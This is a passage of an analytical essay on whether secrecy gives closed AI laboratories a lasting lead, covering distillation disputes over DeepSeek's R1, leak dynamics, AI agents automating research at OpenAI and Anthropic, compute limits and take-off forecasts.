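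A product also gives away information just by working. Suppose a laboratory has five equally promising ideas, only one of which will succeed, and needs two months to test each. If it tests them one at a time, it will take six months on average to find the right one. If a rival's product reveals which idea works, the laboratory needs only two months. This can happen even if the product doesn't reveal how the rival made the idea work, and no publication rule can prevent this kind of leak.

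Distillation lets followers train their own models directly on the answers of a closed laboratory's product. SemiAnalysis concludes that "nothing stays secret forever", especially with distillation, and that the only question is how long a secret lasts.

### From o1 to R1

The race to copy OpenAI's first reasoning model shows several of these channels at once.

| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
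|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview of its own reasoning model | 69 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 84 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | 99 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases the weights of R1 | 130 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 216 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek releases an improved R1 | 258 |

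OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and that the model did better when it had longer to think. It did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which made the full reasoning harder to copy. Other laboratories still knew from the first day that the approach worked. They could also build on existing research, since by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more time to think.

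DeepSeek published its training method along with R1's weights. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers to math and programming problems, among others, where a computer could check the answers, and the model learned to reason at length. Any laboratory, open or closed, could then use the method.

How long OpenAI's lead lasted depends on what counts as catching up. By Raschka's measure, R1 matched o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview came out. On SemiAnalysis' tests, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and the gap closed only with an improved version of R1, 258 days after o1-preview came out. By both dates OpenAI had announced a newer model, o3. It announced o3 a month before R1 came out and released it 117 days after the announcement. A comparison of public models on the day of R1's release would therefore have understated OpenAI's lead.

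### The dispute over distillation

American officials say DeepSeek had more help than this account suggests. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and used the results to train R1 and its predecessor, V3. The three agencies accuse Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of similar campaigns, and say the six companies together took billions of tokens through millions of requests. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

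The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic had earlier alleged that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China rejected the agencies' accusations, and a foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to self-reliance and strength in science, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

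People who accept that distillation happens still disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views appear in the Reuters investigation, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

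The amount of distilled data doesn't show how much a model gained from it. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.2 per cent of the 5.7 trillion that Moonshot used to train its 16-billion-parameter Muon model, so distillation cannot have supplied most of what such a model learns. But a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect. For example, 1,000 worked examples from a Google model turned Qwen into a strong reasoner. The Reuters investigation describes a similar project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

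Chinese laboratories have made advances of their own. Moonshot adapted Muon to a trillion-parameter model and published Attention Residuals, neither of which it could have copied from an American chatbot's answers. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that distillation from Claude was clearly part of that model's success, but far from all of it. Kimi K3 is also the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters, which explains many of its gains. Its score was roughly in line with the earlier trend in Chinese models.

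Distillation shortens a lead without necessarily ending it, because followers can copy a model only after they have access to it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A closed laboratory can protect itself best by delaying release, but it loses revenue while it waits. It can also make its answers less useful for training. The American agencies suggest varying the answers, limiting how much reasoning they contain and quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model, though honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse service.

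### Why the gap is not a clean test of secrecy

A lag of three or four months would be due entirely to secrecy only if open and closed developers differed in nothing else.

Open-weight developers also keep much of their work private, including many of their methods, so the comparison is mostly between companies that withhold their weights and companies that release them. It provides little evidence about how fast a group of fully open projects would improve.

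Open developers also differ greatly in how far they trail the closed frontier. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The 84-day gap between them is almost as long as Kimi's own lag. Keeping a model closed does not guarantee a lead either. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, launched in September 2025, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. An open-weight Qwen model from two months earlier had scored 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

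The amount of training computation differs even more. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as many, and xAI trained Grok 4 with about 86 times as many. The figures for the two closed models are speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4, yet it scored slightly higher. With equal hardware, Moonshot might have caught up sooner or even taken the lead. But it may have needed so little computing power because it could learn from models that others had paid to develop.

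If the closed laboratories published all their methods, the lag would probably shrink but not disappear, because a follower would still have to obtain enough chips and complete its own training run. If that took the follower two months longer than the leader, secrecy would account for at most the other two months of a four-month lag.

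## Whether AI that does AI research favours closed projects

A closed laboratory gives up the help of outside contributors, whom it could once replace only by hiring. If its AI can do research, it can instead run thousands of copies of a model that no competitor has. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, almost entirely out of public view.

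In the break-even model, one of 50 equal projects that can use a tenth of the others' work gains 5.9 units a year by sharing and one unit alone. An isolated project could keep up if a private AI model made its researchers six times as productive and nobody else had similar help. But if the others had a public model that made them three times as productive, each sharing project would gain 3 × 5.9 = 17.7 units a year, compared with six for the isolated project. Automation therefore favours isolation only if the private model is much better at research than the models everyone else can use.

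Copies of one model may also tend to propose the same ideas, so they would replace the labour of outside contributors more easily than the variety of ideas those contributors bring.

### How a lead grows

A fixed lead matters more the faster capability doubles, as in Yudkowsky's example of a competitor seven days behind. With a three-month lead, a project's capability is about 1.19 times its competitor's if capability doubles yearly (2^(3 ÷ 12)), and 8 times if it doubles monthly.

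The lead in months can also grow if AI speeds up only the leader's research. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and begins doubling its capability every six months, while its rival still takes a year to double. After one year, the leader is 2.4 times as capable as the rival, which would need another 15 months to reach the level the leader has by then.

Leaks limit how far a closed project can get ahead. If rivals learn everything the leader knows after three months and can use it immediately, they are never more than three months behind. The table gives the largest possible ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's.

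| Leader's capability doubles every | Secrets last 1 month | Secrets last 3 months | Secrets last 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

Partial leaks also stop the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's from growing for ever. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every six months, and the rival's own work doubles its capability every year. Without leaks, the gap between them would grow by a twelfth of a doubling each month. If leaks close the gap at a rate of a fifth a month, it stops growing at five-twelfths of a doubling, where the leader is 1.33 times as capable as the rival. If the leader doubles its capability every month instead, the gap settles at about 4.6 doublings, a ratio of 24.

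A faster leader therefore gains more from secrets that last equally long, but AI may also help rivals copy faster. If research and copying both become ten times as fast, so that capability doubles every 1.2 months and secrets last nine days instead of three months, the largest ratio is still 1.19. Some kinds of copying are easier to speed up than others. An agent can turn a hint into working code overnight, but it cannot make a rival's engineer change jobs sooner or connect a new data centre to the electricity grid.

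### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's programming agents complete researchers' tasks by themselves. In October they completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

| Type of task | Completed without human help |
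|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

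In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI explained how it then measured success. An AI system examined the agents' work, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged the outcome when it could determine one. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The agents' role in choosing ideas was smaller. When researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining specialists said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that a person had come up with the main idea, but that it had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

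When AI agents complete more research tasks, research does not speed up by the same amount, because the remaining work still takes as long as before. Suppose agents do 80 per cent of a laboratory's work ten times as fast and the other 20 per cent is unchanged. A project that took 100 days then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

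### Whether the models themselves improve faster

The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In findings published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its own successors.

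METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said the acceleration might be smaller than it looked, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

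Some of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

Outsiders cannot verify most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

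In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's own AI research, although AI wrote more than 75 per cent of its production code. The evidence included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian summary. The share of code changes that DeepMind handed entirely to agents rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September, and people still had to work on the rest.

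| Laboratory | Measure | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Recent ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own version of Epoch AI's capability index | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| OpenAI | Its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate | 14 points a year, since late 2024 | 16.4 points a year, since August 2025 | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Its own index of 92 tests | 0.091 points a month, before April 2026 | 0.118 points a month, since April 2026 | 1.3, not statistically significant |

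The indexes and periods differ, so the ratios do not show which laboratory benefits most from AI. DeepMind's result also does not rule out a real acceleration of about 30 per cent, because a few months of data could not distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

Google's leaders have made stronger claims than the report does. On 14 October its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.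 Progress may have accelerated after DeepMind collected its data, but executives have reason to impress investors, and none of these remarks came with a new measurement.

If the ratios for Anthropic and DeepMind were comparable and stayed the same, Anthropic would make 1.9 years of progress at the old pace each year and DeepMind 1.3. Without leaks, the gap between them would widen each year by 0.6 years of old-pace progress, which DeepMind would take about five and a half months to cover. That would be a substantial change in a field where leads last months, but it would be far from a local take-off.

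### Whether computing power holds automated research back

A laboratory can copy an automated researcher, but each copy needs chips, and so do the experiments it proposes. If the laboratory's chips allow 100 large experiments a year, having a hundred times as many researchers won't let it run more. In its September report, OpenAI called computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

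In August, OpenAI's researchers showed how readily they use any chips they can get. When the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, but researchers' greater use of chips for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described a shortage even though the world's supply of AI computing power had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

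People who expect rapid acceleration reply that better ideas can produce more progress from the same chips. Suppose 10 of the laboratory's 100 experiments lead to an improvement. If automated researchers double that success rate by choosing better experiments, the laboratory finds 20 improvements. If they also cut the computing power each experiment needs to a quarter, it can run 400 experiments and find 80 improvements, eight times the original number.

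METR's findings give this reply some support. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and it saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in its final view. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that more efficient use of computing power seemed to be a very large part of the acceleration.

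Anthropic may still have needed more chips. Its computing power could have kept growing at the usual rate and supplied the usual amount of progress, while better methods added the rest. Experiments that use little computing power are also not always enough, because researchers have to test some ideas on large models, as they did with Muon.

A shortage of chips restrains a closed leader, but it restrains small open projects even more.

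### Forecasts of a fast and a slow take-off

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's report. Its forecasters now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless laboratories deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected the superhuman researcher in about 2030. thezvi puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50 per cent.

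The new evidence accounted for much of this change. The AI Futures Project's previous update had moved its dates only slightly. METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the group's original scenario, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had put the chance of the acceleration that occurred at about 4 per cent. But the forecast relies heavily on one laboratory and on evidence that Anthropic mostly withheld.

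Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In a November debate with Kokotajlo, he said they disagreed mainly about whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. In that scenario, better AIs use the same chips more efficiently to produce still better AIs, and the cycle repeats through many tenfold improvements before it stops. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years and thought the evidence too weak to support a higher estimate, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

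Kokotajlo argued that AI companies were close to automating the whole research process. He leaned slightly towards this happening in 2027 and thought progress would then accelerate. He also expected faster research to remove weaknesses of current systems, such as needing a lot of data to learn something.

These forecasts cover only how fast AI will improve, but the size of a company's lead depends on that speed. Erdil described the fast scenario as roughly ten years of progress in six months. A three-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, or a factor of 32 if capability used to double yearly. If progress is slower, as he expects, a three-month lead would stay much closer to the factor of 1.19 it gives at the old pace, and leaks would have time to narrow it.

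Another estimate supports the slower view. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in September that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. If his threshold corresponds to the one in Burtsev's model, the reproduction number is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Each gain then leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on. A 10 per cent improvement ends up as 11 to 12.5 per cent, so a secret improvement would benefit its owner only slightly more than its immediate effect does.

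Naam made that estimate before METR published its findings. In November he argued that benchmark trends still exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. His objection also applies to the index that METR used, which shows how quickly models improve on well-specified tasks but is a weaker guide to the messier work that agents would have to take over.

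### What automation does for projects that share

Projects that share their work can use AI researchers too. They can run open-weight models, or they can pay for a closed model and publish the results. One such closed model, Claude Fable 5, did best among the AI agents in the NanoGPT contest.

Projects that share their work are at a disadvantage if the best research models stay private. Suppose ten equal projects would each make one unit of progress a year alone, and each can use a tenth of the others' work. Suppose also that a closed laboratory's private model doubles the speed of its research, while the models available to everyone make research 1.5 times as fast. A sharing project then gains 1.5 × 1.9 = 2.85 units a year, more than the 2 units of a closed laboratory that uses no outside work. But a closed laboratory that also reads what the other nine publish gains 2 + 0.1 × 9 × 1.5 =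 3.35 units. Automation gives this laboratory a larger lead but no reason to stop using outside work.

Outsiders' agents were still poor at open-ended research in the summer of 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data, and they stopped before spending half of their budget for model use. The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and laboratories have since released stronger models.

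Agents may be more useful to sharers for adapting other people's improvements than for finding new ones. Adapting is easier because someone has already shown that the method works, and a test can show whether the new version does too. In the break-even model, easier adaptation raises transferability. If transferability among 50 projects rises from 0.1 to 0.2, each project's gain increases from 5.9 to 10.8 units a year.

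OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are not yet reliable at every part of this work. They completed 58 per cent of analytical tasks and 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Rewriting a method for different chips is closer to infrastructure work than to analysis, or closer to writing serving code, where agents succeeded only a quarter of the time. A closed laboratory can also use its agents to adapt published methods, and its agents may be better.

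Automation may leave projects with fewer published discoveries to adapt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions in METR's report partly because describing what drives the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He gave both safety and commercial reasons. Laboratories have the least reason to share discoveries that lead to further ones. If agents doubled transferability from 0.1 to 0.2 but half of the 50 projects stopped publishing, each project that still shared would gain 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.8 units a year, slightly less than before.
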